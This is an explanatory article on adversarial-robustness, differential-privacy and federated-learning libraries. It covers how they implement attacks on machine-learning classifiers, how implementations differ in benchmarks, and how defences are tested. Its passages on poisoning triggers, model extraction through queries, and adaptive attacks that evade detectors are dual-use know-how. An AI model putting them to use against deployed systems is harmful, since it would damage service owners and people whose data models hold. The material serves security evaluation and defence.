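# Adversarial robustness toolkits and privacy-preserving learning libraries: what they offer and where they fall short

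## What the libraries protect and against whom

Adversarial robustness toolkits and privacy-preserving learning libraries are open-source packages, mostly in Python, that help developers protect machine-learning models and their training data. They implement attacks and defences, most of which first appeared in research papers, so that a developer can run them with a few lines of code.

The libraries fall into three families by use. Developers use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and CleverHans to attack a model and see how easily it breaks, and ART also contains defences. They use Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX-Privacy to train a model under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one person's data. Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and FATE are for federated learning, in which organisations that cannot pool their data, usually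 hospitals, train a model together. Each keeps its own data and sends model updates to a server.

### Four threats

A model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. To decide which way to adjust them, the training code computes a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly.

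A model with parameters θ has loss L(θ, x, y) on input x with correct answer y. Training adjusts θ to lower L. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of L with respect to x to find which small changes to the input would raise the loss fastest. Much of the attack code in the toolkits uses this gradient.

IBM Research's announcement of version 1.4 of the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts attacks on models into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

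In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. For example, an attacker might add faint, carefully computed noise to a photograph of a stop sign so that the model labels it a speed limit sign, although a person would notice nothing odd. An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, in the training data. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes an attacker who plants doctored examples in the training set of a traffic-sign model. The resulting model reads ordinary signs accurately but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. The trigger can be this crude because the model has learned to respond to it, whereas an evasion attacker has to find a weakness that is already there.

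Extraction means copying a model through queries. For example, if a lender sells credit scores through an online service, a rival can submit thousands of invented applicants, record the scores, and train a new model on the applicant-score pairs. The rival then has a model close to the lender's without having seen its parameters.

Inference attacks target the training data, and ART 1.4 introduced three kinds. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, a correct guess that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows that a person's record was in the data, knows a few of its fields, and uses the model to infer another, such as salary. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs typical features of the training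 data. IBM Research's demonstration recovered a representative image of each of the ten handwritten digits from a digit classifier. Those images reveal nothing private, but the same method might if used on a more sensitive model.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one, such as making the model read "stop" as "speed limit". Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have full access to the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, to black-box, where they can only send queries and see the answers.

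An attacker with black-box access may see a score for every possible label or only the winning label, depending on the service. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists attacks for both cases. The Zeroth-Order Optimization attack estimates a gradient from changes in the scores, while HopSkipJump uses only the winning label.

What the attacker can do needs a number. For evasion the usual choice is a perturbation limit, a cap on the size of the change v that turns the input x into x + v. Two ways of measuring that size dominate:

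- L2 norm: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²), the ordinary straight-line length of the change.
- L-infinity norm: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

A claim of robustness under an L-infinity limit does not carry over to an L2 limit, or the reverse, because the two limits permit quite different attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 lets the attacker shift every number by up to 0.03, which is seven or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale and hard to see. Shifting them all by the full 0.03 produces a change with an L2 length of 0.03 × √150,528, or about 11.6. An L2 limit of 11.6 would permit that same change, but it would also let the attacker switch about 135 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched.

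The sample code on *Foolbox*'s page on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages, shows how a developer applies such a threat model. The developer wraps a model, declares that pixel values run from 0 to 1, picks an L-infinity attack, and passes in eight limits from 0 to 1.0. For each limit, Foolbox returns the altered images and a record of which ones fooled the model. The developer can use that record to calculate robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the stated attack and limit. Foolbox's code calls these limits "epsilons", but they are unrelated to the epsilon in differential privacy.

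Evasion attackers can also make changes that a small norm does not cover. ART includes adversarial patches, which are conspicuous but confined to one part of the image, and spatial transformations, which rotate or shift the image. The other threats need different measures of what the attacker can do. These are the share of training examples the attacker controls for poisoning, the number of queries for extraction, and what the attacker already knows about the target's record for inference.

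### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy addresses inference, and it does so without listing attacks. Take a training set D and another, D′, that differs from it in one unit of data. These are neighbouring datasets. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

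The probability of any observation about the trained model with a given person's data is at most e^ε times its probability without that data, plus δ. Because D and D′ can be swapped, the limit holds in both directions. It holds regardless of the attacker's skill or computing power.

The factor e^ε grows exponentially with ε. It is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker initially sees a 50% chance that a record was in the training set. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 73% sure that it was if ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit rises to 99.995%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

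Actual attacks may fall well short of these limits. IBM Research ran ART's membership inference attacks against a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and found that differentially private training made the attacks less successful at ε = 10 as well as at ε = 1. This is evidence only about the attacks and model tested, while the formula also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet.

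The definition allows probabilities to exceed the ε bound by up to δ. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withheld it, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one person on average. Practitioners therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy limits only what can be learned about a person because their data was included. If a model learns from a medical study that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can still draw conclusions about a smoker, whether or not that smoker took part.

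The guarantee depends on what "differs in one unit" means, and the phrase leaves two choices open. The first is the operation that turns D into D′. Under the add/remove convention, D′ has one unit more or fewer than D; under the replace convention, the two are the same size but one unit has different contents. Suppose the code adds up vectors of length at most C, as differentially private training does with gradients. Adding or removing one vector changes the sum by at most C, but replacing one can change it by 2C if the new vector points the opposite way. The largest possible change is the sensitivity of the sum, and the noise needed for a given ε grows in proportion to it. The same code with the same noise therefore has a larger ε under the replace convention, up to double, even though it reveals the same information.

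The other choice is whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. If a patient has twenty scans in a hospital's training set, each a separate record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 20 for the patient. Each record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e, so twenty records can change it by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

Developers can easily make this choice without noticing. In the Opacus example on PyPI, the developer passes a model, an optimizer (the code that updates the parameters) and a data loader to a function called make_private, along with a noise level and a cap on gradient length. None of those settings specifies the unit. The unit is whatever counts as one item in the dataset, such as a scan, a sentence or a patient's whole file.

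In federated learning, the unit of privacy can also be the participant. One of Flower's examples uses Opacus for "sample level" privacy, where the unit is a single training example. Flower's fixed-clipping strategies instead cap the size of each participant's whole update, so the unit is everything that a phone or a hospital contributes. In August 2026, Flower (2026) added a privacy accountant to these strategies as a research preview. The accountant adds up ε and δ over successive rounds and blocks the next release if it would exceed a set maximum.

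For these reasons, "ε = 3" is a guarantee only when stated with δ and which change to the data it covers, as in "ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁷, for adding or removing all of one patient's records."

### How the three families developed

CleverHans was released in 2016 to benchmark models' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge presented Foolbox at a workshop the next year, and a 2020 rewrite let the same code run natively in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main frameworks for building neural networks. IBM released ART in 2018. Version 1.0 extended support beyond neural networks to older kinds of model and to tabular data, the kind most businesses have. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and version 1.4, released later that year, was the first to cover all four threats.

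Google released TensorFlow Privacy in 2019, and Facebook followed with Opacus for PyTorch in 2020. In February 2024, TensorFlow split its library into two packages, one for training with differential privacy and one for testing how much a model leaks. JAX-Privacy began as research code for image classification at DeepMind, according to Google's *JAX Privacy documentation*. Balle and McKenna (2025) announced version 1.0 in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

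The federated frameworks developed alongside these libraries. FATE became open source in February 2019, according to FATE's *An Industrial Grade Federated Learning Framework*. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Flower came out of a research project at the University of Oxford in 2020. Intel and a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania built OpenFL for a medical project on tumour images, according to its PyPI page. NVIDIA offers FLARE for taking federated training from simulation to production. PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, has a slightly different purpose, which is to let an analyst run computations on data that stays on someone else's server.

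The newest releases of these libraries date from July 2021 to late 2026, and many toolkits no longer have active maintainers. Where a project's own page shows no date, the date comes from a package tracker: Snyk's *cleverhans* entry for CleverHans, PyUp for Foolbox and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page for ART. For TensorFlow Privacy and PySyft, the tracker depscope showed no newer version in May 2026.

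| Library | What a developer uses it for | Threats it addresses | Latest release | Newest version as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Attacking models to benchmark them | Evasion | 4.0.0 (July 2021) | April 2026 |
| Foolbox | Attacking models in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | Evasion | 3.3.4 (March 2024) | December 2026 |
| ART | Attacking and hardening many kinds of model | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | June 2026 |
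| TensorFlow Privacy | Training with differential privacy in TensorFlow | Inference | 0.9.0 (February 2024) | May 2026 |
| Opacus | Training with differential privacy in PyTorch | Inference | 1.6.0 (no date shown) | November 2026 |
| JAX-Privacy | Training with differential privacy in JAX and Keras | Inference | 2.0.0 (April 2026) | April 2026 |
| Flower | Federated training with almost any framework | Exposure of raw data; inference, with optional differential privacy | 1.43.0 (no date shown) | November 2026 |
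| NVIDIA FLARE | Federated training, from simulation to production | Exposure of raw data; inference, with optional differential privacy and encryption | 2.9.1 (late 2026) | November 2026 |
| FATE | Federated training between companies | Exposure of raw data; inference by other participants, through encrypted computation | 2.2.0 (July 2024) | July 2025 |
| OpenFL | Federated training, first for medical images | Exposure of raw data; eavesdropping on the connection | 1.9 (no date shown) | December 2026 |
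| PySyft | Analysing data on its owner's server | Exposure of raw data to the analyst | 0.9.5 (February 2025) | May 2026 |

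## How toolkit attacks work and why the same attack differs between libraries

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack is a search for a harmful change to the input, and if the search is poor, the model looks more robust than it is. Attacks with the same name in two libraries can give different robust accuracies for the same model because the libraries' programmers chose different settings or made mistakes.

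### How one attack runs on many frameworks

PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn compute predictions and gradients differently. Zantedeschi, Baracaldo and colleagues (2018) built ART to support all three. ART puts the model in a wrapper, called an estimator, so that each attack doesn't have to be rewritten for every framework.

For an image classifier in PyTorch, the user gives the wrapper the model, its loss function, the shape of one input and the number of classes. The clip_values setting holds the lowest and highest values that an input may contain. The preprocessing setting is a pair of numbers, a and b, which the wrapper uses to compute (x − a) / b from each input x and pass the result to the model. The defaults, 0 and 1, leave x unchanged.

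The wrapper then offers the same functions for every framework, as Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* sets out. Its predict function returns the model's outputs, and loss_gradient returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A white-box attack needs little else, so the same attack code works for any model whose wrapper has loss_gradient. For a model that the user can only query, the toolbox has a BlackBoxClassifier, which needs only a function that takes inputs and returns predicted classes, such as a call to someone else's online service.

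The attack is a separate object that the user creates from the wrapper and a few settings, such as the perturbation limit. The user then calls its generate function on a batch of inputs. For most attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) module *art.attacks.evasion*, this returns only an array of altered inputs, so the user has to run predict on them and count the errors. Foolbox also returns a record of which inputs fooled the model.

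If the user supplies no labels, most ART attacks use the model's own predictions as labels and push the input away from them. When the model already gets an image wrong, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may move it to the right one. A developer who counts correct answers after the attack would then score that image as robust. Developers can avoid this error by supplying the true labels or counting only images that the model got right before the attack.

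### Wrong ranges and missing preprocessing

The heart-library package builds on ART, and an example in its *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch* sets clip_values to (0, 255) and preprocessing to (0.0, 255). The images hold brightness values from 0 to 255, and the wrapper divides them by 255 before passing them to the model. The perturbation limit must be in the same units as the images, so a common research limit of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 8 here. If a developer enters 8/255 anyway, the attack can change each value by only about a thirtieth of one brightness step, and almost any model will look robust.

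The opposite mistake makes a robust model look vulnerable. If images are scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 lets the attacker replace the whole picture. A wrong clip_values setting can have a similar effect. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the user enters (0, 1), the attack reduces every value above 1 to 1. The picture turns almost black, so the model fails and the attack appears to have succeeded.

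Preprocessing errors are harder to spot. Developers often train image models on standardised values, which they get by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If they leave this step out of the wrapper's settings, the model receives inputs unlike its training data and makes mistakes that the attack did not cause. If they standardise the images before passing them to the wrapper, the limit on the attack's changes applies to the standardised values. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 0.03 on those values is only 0.0075 on the original scale, a quarter of the intended limit.

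A developer can detect missing preprocessing by running the wrapper on unaltered images and comparing its accuracy with the model's known accuracy. This test doesn't detect a limit set in the wrong units, so the developer also has to measure the largest change in the altered images and convert it back to brightness steps.

Library developers also make these mistakes. According to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.5.1*, ART 1.5.1 fixed an attack called PixelThreshold, which had scaled 0-to-255 images wrongly. One of its search methods had also run for a single iteration instead of the number the user set.

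### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Take a model with three inputs, weights (2, −3, 1) and bias 0, which answers "yes" when its score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is

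2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so the model answers "yes". Suppose that is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack should lower the inputs with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. With a limit of 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), and the score is

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.1.

The answer flips to "no". The score fell by 0.6, which is the limit times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1). Images are easy to attack because this sum has so many terms. In a linear model with a weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image, a limit of 0.03 lets an attack move the score by about 4.5, even if the weights average 0.001 in size.

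For a linear model, no change within the limit lowers the score more than FGSM's single step. Neural networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change as the input changes. One large step can overshoot, which is why FGSM tends to underestimate how vulnerable a network is.

### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

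xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which brings the input back inside the limit after every step. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.10, if a pixel started at 0.50 and the latest step took it to 0.63, projection sets it to 0.60. The attack also clips pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1.

The step size must suit the number of steps. Twenty steps of 0.01ε can cover at most a fifth of the distance to the limit. Very large steps jump from one side of the permitted region to the other and can miss inputs in between that would fool the model. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε to test small networks on pictures of clothing.

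PGD usually begins at a random point within the limit, because following the gradient from the original image may not lead to a successful attack. A restart repeats the attack from another random point. Durgule ran three restarts for each image and counted the image as robust only if every attempt failed. Restarts can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it, and each one takes as much computation as the first attempt.

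The random start also distinguishes PGD from an older attack, the basic iterative method. In CleverHans, the ProjectedGradientDescent class runs either attack, depending on the random-start setting. A report that a model "survived PGD in CleverHans" could therefore refer to either one.

### APGD and the choice of loss

Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses the step size as it goes. It first computes an ordinary PGD step, z, and then mixes it with the previous movement:

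z = Π(xₜ + αₜ × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

The last term is momentum, which keeps the search moving in a direction that has been working. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far and refines it with smaller steps.

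The user still has to choose the loss. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If a model scores three labels at 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, the cross-entropy is about 0.14. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten doesn't change its answer to any input, but it lowers the cross-entropy in this example to about 0.000000002. The gradient shrinks too and can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to the attack although the model is no more robust.

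The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem. A logit is a raw score before the model turns it into a probability. The DLR loss is

−(correct label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, it equals −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 for scores of 50, 30 and 10.

Libraries set different defaults for these settings. ART's documentation gives APGD five random starts, up to 100 iterations for each, a limit of 0.3 and the wrapped model's own loss. The source code of Torchattacks, an attack library for PyTorch, gives its version one start, ten iterations, a limit of 8/255 and cross-entropy. With the defaults, a developer may run up to 500 iterations in ART and ten in Torchattacks, under limits that differ almost tenfold.

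### Fixed-budget, minimum-norm and black-box attacks

FGSM, PGD and APGD are fixed-budget attacks. The user sets a limit on the size of the change, and the attack looks for the most damaging change within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. In the three-input example, the smallest L-infinity change that brings the score to zero is 0.5 / 6, or about 0.083. A fixed-budget attack would fail with a limit of 0.05 and succeed with a limit of 0.1. A minimum-norm attack finds this threshold for each input, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every limit.

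The best-known minimum-norm attack, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change to the input plus a penalty for leaving the model's answer correct. A constant sets the weight of the penalty, and the attack tries several values to find one that fools the model with as little change as possible.

Unlike those methods, which need gradients, the boundary attack in ART needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and works back towards the original image. At each iteration it tries small random moves that keep roughly the same distance from the original, then a small move closer. It keeps a move only if the model is still wrong, and it adjusts its step size according to how often moves succeed. It ends with an image that resembles the original but lies just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

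The attack's drawback is the number of queries it needs. ART's defaults allow 5,000 iterations, each with up to 25 trials of 20 samples, so the sideways moves alone could take up to 2.5 million queries for one image. That would be impractical against an online service that charges for queries or limits their rate.

### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attack's implementation matters. It tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries: ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). It also tested the inventors' own code where they had published it. The targets were nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and four for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). In each group, one network was undefended and the rest had various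 defences. All 102 implementations ran on CIFAR-10, but only the 35 more promising ones ran on ImageNet.

AttackBench limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. An ordinary PGD step uses one forward pass to compute a prediction and one backward pass to compute a gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. Once an attack reached the limit, AttackBench gave it correct predictions and zero gradients so that it could make no more progress. AttackBench also saved the smallest successful change to the image found at any point. Some libraries return only the last attempt, even if an earlier one was better, so their users may get worse results than AttackBench recorded.

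To compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at up to ten perturbation limits. They doubled the limit after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed in on the smallest limit that worked. They left the libraries' other settings at their defaults, except that they shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack because its defaults would have exceeded the budget.

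Their score, optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on each image. Plot robust accuracy against the perturbation limit, and a stronger attack gives a curve that falls sooner, with a smaller area beneath it. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the limit at which the best results leave no image correctly classified, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area for the best results. Then

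optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.1 and 0.3. The best area is 0.2. An attack that needs changes of 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 0.25, so its optimality is (0.3 − 0.25) / (0.3 − 0.2), or 50%. Optimality is not a success rate, since this attack fooled the model on both images and scored 50% because it needed twice the smallest known change on one of them. The final score is an average over the models.

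The table gives averages over the five CIFAR-10 models for three attacks. L1, a third way to measure a change, is the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes.

| Attack and limit | Inventors' code | AdvLib | Foolbox | Torchattacks | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | – | – | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| PGD, L-infinity | – | 93% | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| APGD, L-infinity | 97% | 96% | – | see below | 77% |
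| APGD, L2 | 93% | 91% | – | see below | 72% |
| APGD, L1 | 91% | 81% | – | – | 26% |

FGSM involves almost no implementation choices, and its scores agree across the libraries that offer it. PGD adds multiple steps, starting points and projection, and its scores differ slightly between libraries. APGD has the most components, and its scores differ the most.

The most quoted gap is for L1, where APGD scored 90.9% in one implementation and 26% in ART. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute the higher score to AdvLib, but in the original results it belongs to the code from APGD's inventors. AdvLib's own L1 scores average about 81%.

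Rony, who worked on AttackBench, also co-wrote AdvLib, and members of the AttackBench team invented several of the top-ranked attacks. The formula leaves little room for favouritism, and the benchmark's code is public, but the team chose the budget, which affects the results.

### Why the scores differ

Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's low APGD score to its five random starts; AdvLib and the inventors' code use one. The search over ten limits leaves about 200 passes for each, enough for one start of 100 steps. Five full starts would use 1,000 passes on a single limit, half the budget, so the attack runs out of passes before reaching smaller limits.

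This explanation also suggests that the 26% overstates the problem for most users, because a developer who tests one limit with no cap on passes gets five chances to break each image instead of one. Part of the L1 gap may also come from the algorithm. The inventors' score comes from a version of APGD that they redesigned for L1 limits in 2021, whereas ART's documentation refers only to the 2020 attack.

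The gaps under the other limits are smaller but still matter, because they are often widest on defended models. Under an L-infinity limit, ART's APGD scored 93% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, against 99% for the inventors' code. On a network defended by training on adversarial examples, the scores were 64% and 98%. A developer who tried ART's version on an undefended model first would see little sign of this weakness.

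The choice of loss mattered even more on ImageNet, where the results show that code from an attack's inventors is not always the safest choice. The inventors' APGD used cross-entropy by default and scored 36% under an L2 limit and 39% under L-infinity. AdvLib's version used DLR and scored 96% and 97%.

Some implementations use more backward passes than they need. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs the gradient of the difference between two scores. ART computes a gradient for each score and subtracts them, which takes two backward passes where one would do. ART's version therefore runs fewer steps than a single-pass version given the same budget of passes.

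Foolbox also has weaknesses. Its version of the fast minimum-norm attack averaged 54% under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, compared with 91% for AdvLib's.

When Cinà and colleagues ran Torchattacks' APGD on batches of CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, roughly the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. When they ran it on one image at a time, it matched the best implementations. The batch run still received an optimality score of 66% on the undefended network, although the formula should give an attack that does nothing a score of about zero. Optimality scores are therefore unreliable for attacks with low success rates. ART's APGD doesn't have this problem, since it eventually fooled the models on at least 94% of images, on average, under each of the three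 norms.

ART does not appear to have changed its APGD since. The release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0* and *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* list no change to it. The online documentation still shows five random starts, but it describes a version older than 1.19, so developers should check the defaults in their installed copy. Users can change both the number of starts and the loss.

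APGD had an earlier, more serious fault in ART 1.14.0, which added a cross-entropy loss with the predictions and correct labels in the wrong order, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI. Version 1.14.1 fixed the order.

### Crashes and missing features

Several implementations failed outright:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from inputs that the model gets wrong, crashes if it cannot find such a starting point for every image.
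- Torchattacks' version of DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's fast minimum-norm attack crashes during projection under an L0 limit, which caps how many values the attacker may change.

Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different limit for each image in a batch. Without that feature, a developer who wants to find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image has to run the images separately or write extra code.

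Unlike a crash, a weak attack finishes normally and overstates the model's robust accuracy, with no error to alert the developer. Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, and 400 of them have an adversarial example within the limit. Its true robust accuracy is 60%. An attack that finds 380 of the 400 gives 62%, and one that finds only 200 gives 80%. As long as the altered images stay within the limit and the wrapper is set up correctly, a poor search can only raise the figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

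A quick way to catch the worst failures is to run an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image. It can then replace the image entirely, so it should fool the model every time. Torchattacks' 5.2% success rate would have revealed the problem immediately. ART's APGD would nearly have passed under L1, with 98.8%, so the test cannot show that an attack is efficient.

Running several implementations gives a tighter bound, as long as the developer counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. No single attack in AttackBench matched the best combined results, which supports AutoAttack's approach of using a standard set of complementary attacks. Library authors can also reuse attacks that already work instead of rewriting them. For example, SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd* calls AdvLib's PGD directly.

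## Toolkit defences and how they are tested

A defence can raise a model's measured robust accuracy by making the model harder to fool or by hindering the test attack's search for inputs that fool it. The second effect gives no real protection, because an attacker can switch to a better attack. Much of the work of testing a defence is finding out which effect raised the score.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences into three approaches: cleaning the input before it reaches the model, rejecting inputs that look adversarial, and training the model on adversarial examples. ART includes all three, along with randomized smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input.

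### Preprocessing and detectors

Preprocessing defences alter the input to remove the attacker's changes. ART's feature squeezing rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. With eight levels between 0 and 1, the levels are about 0.14 apart, so a change of 0.03 leaves roughly four in five values at the same level and moves the rest by the full 0.14. ART can also compress an image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, or replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The developer gives the wrapper a list of these defences, and the wrapper applies them before each prediction. They are popular because they need little computation and work with a model that somebody else has trained.

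A detector leaves inputs unchanged and rejects any that look suspicious. One of ART's detectors is a second classifier that the developer trains to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. Another design compares the model's predictions for the original image and a squeezed copy, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Detectors also reject some ordinary inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives a million ordinary images a day would reject 10,000 of them.

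Both kinds of defence can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who does know can include the detector in the search. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion of the altered input x′, the attack maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − λ × D(x′),

where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The attack then looks for an input that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts.

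*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks of this kind on feature squeezing and on a combination of several detectors. The attacks defeated every defence with small changes to the images. The combined defences were not much stronger than their individual parts, so a developer gains little by switching on several of ART's weak defences at once.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

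minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + v, y) ].

Adversarial training has a min-max objective, in which an evasion attack maximises the loss by altering the inputs and training updates the model's parameters to minimise that maximum. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training code approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, the code attacks the current model, replaces the images with the altered versions, and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on those. It runs a new attack on each batch because the model has changed since the last one.

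Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Ten-step PGD adds ten more of each, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. The best results also need far more data. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that the largest training run for CIFAR-10 used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

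Longer training can also make the model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a run in which robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the hundredth pass through the training data, when the code first reduced the size of its updates to the model. Robust accuracy then fell as training continued. Developers can avoid this by saving copies of the model during training, attacking each one on a separate set of images, and keeping the most robust.

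Adversarial training makes a model robust mainly to the kind of change it trained on, and the developer still has to check that robustness. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a study of TRADES, a popular variant that balances accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images. The study found that with some batch sizes and learning rates, TRADES produced models that looked robust partly because the attack relied on misleading gradients.

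### Randomized smoothing

The defences so far have no proof of robustness, so a developer can only test them by attacking them. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published such a proof for randomized smoothing in 2019. This method turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed one that classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every value.

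Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. No change to the input with an L2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With noise of 0.25, the radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

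The proof works because an attacker who changes the input by v also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to that movement. The share of copies that still get the original answer then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖₂ / σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.2 can lower the share from 90% to 68% at worst, so the original answer still wins. A change of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%, and with a larger change another answer might win.

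The code can't compute the exact probability p, so it estimates p from a sample of noisy copies and allows for a small chance of error, often 0.1%. With 100 copies, the estimate cannot exceed about 0.933 even if every copy gets the same answer, which limits the radius to 0.375 for noise of 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius rises to about 0.95, but the developer has to run the model 100,000 times per image.

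The certificate guarantees that the answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies a model and then deploys it without the noise has no guarantee.

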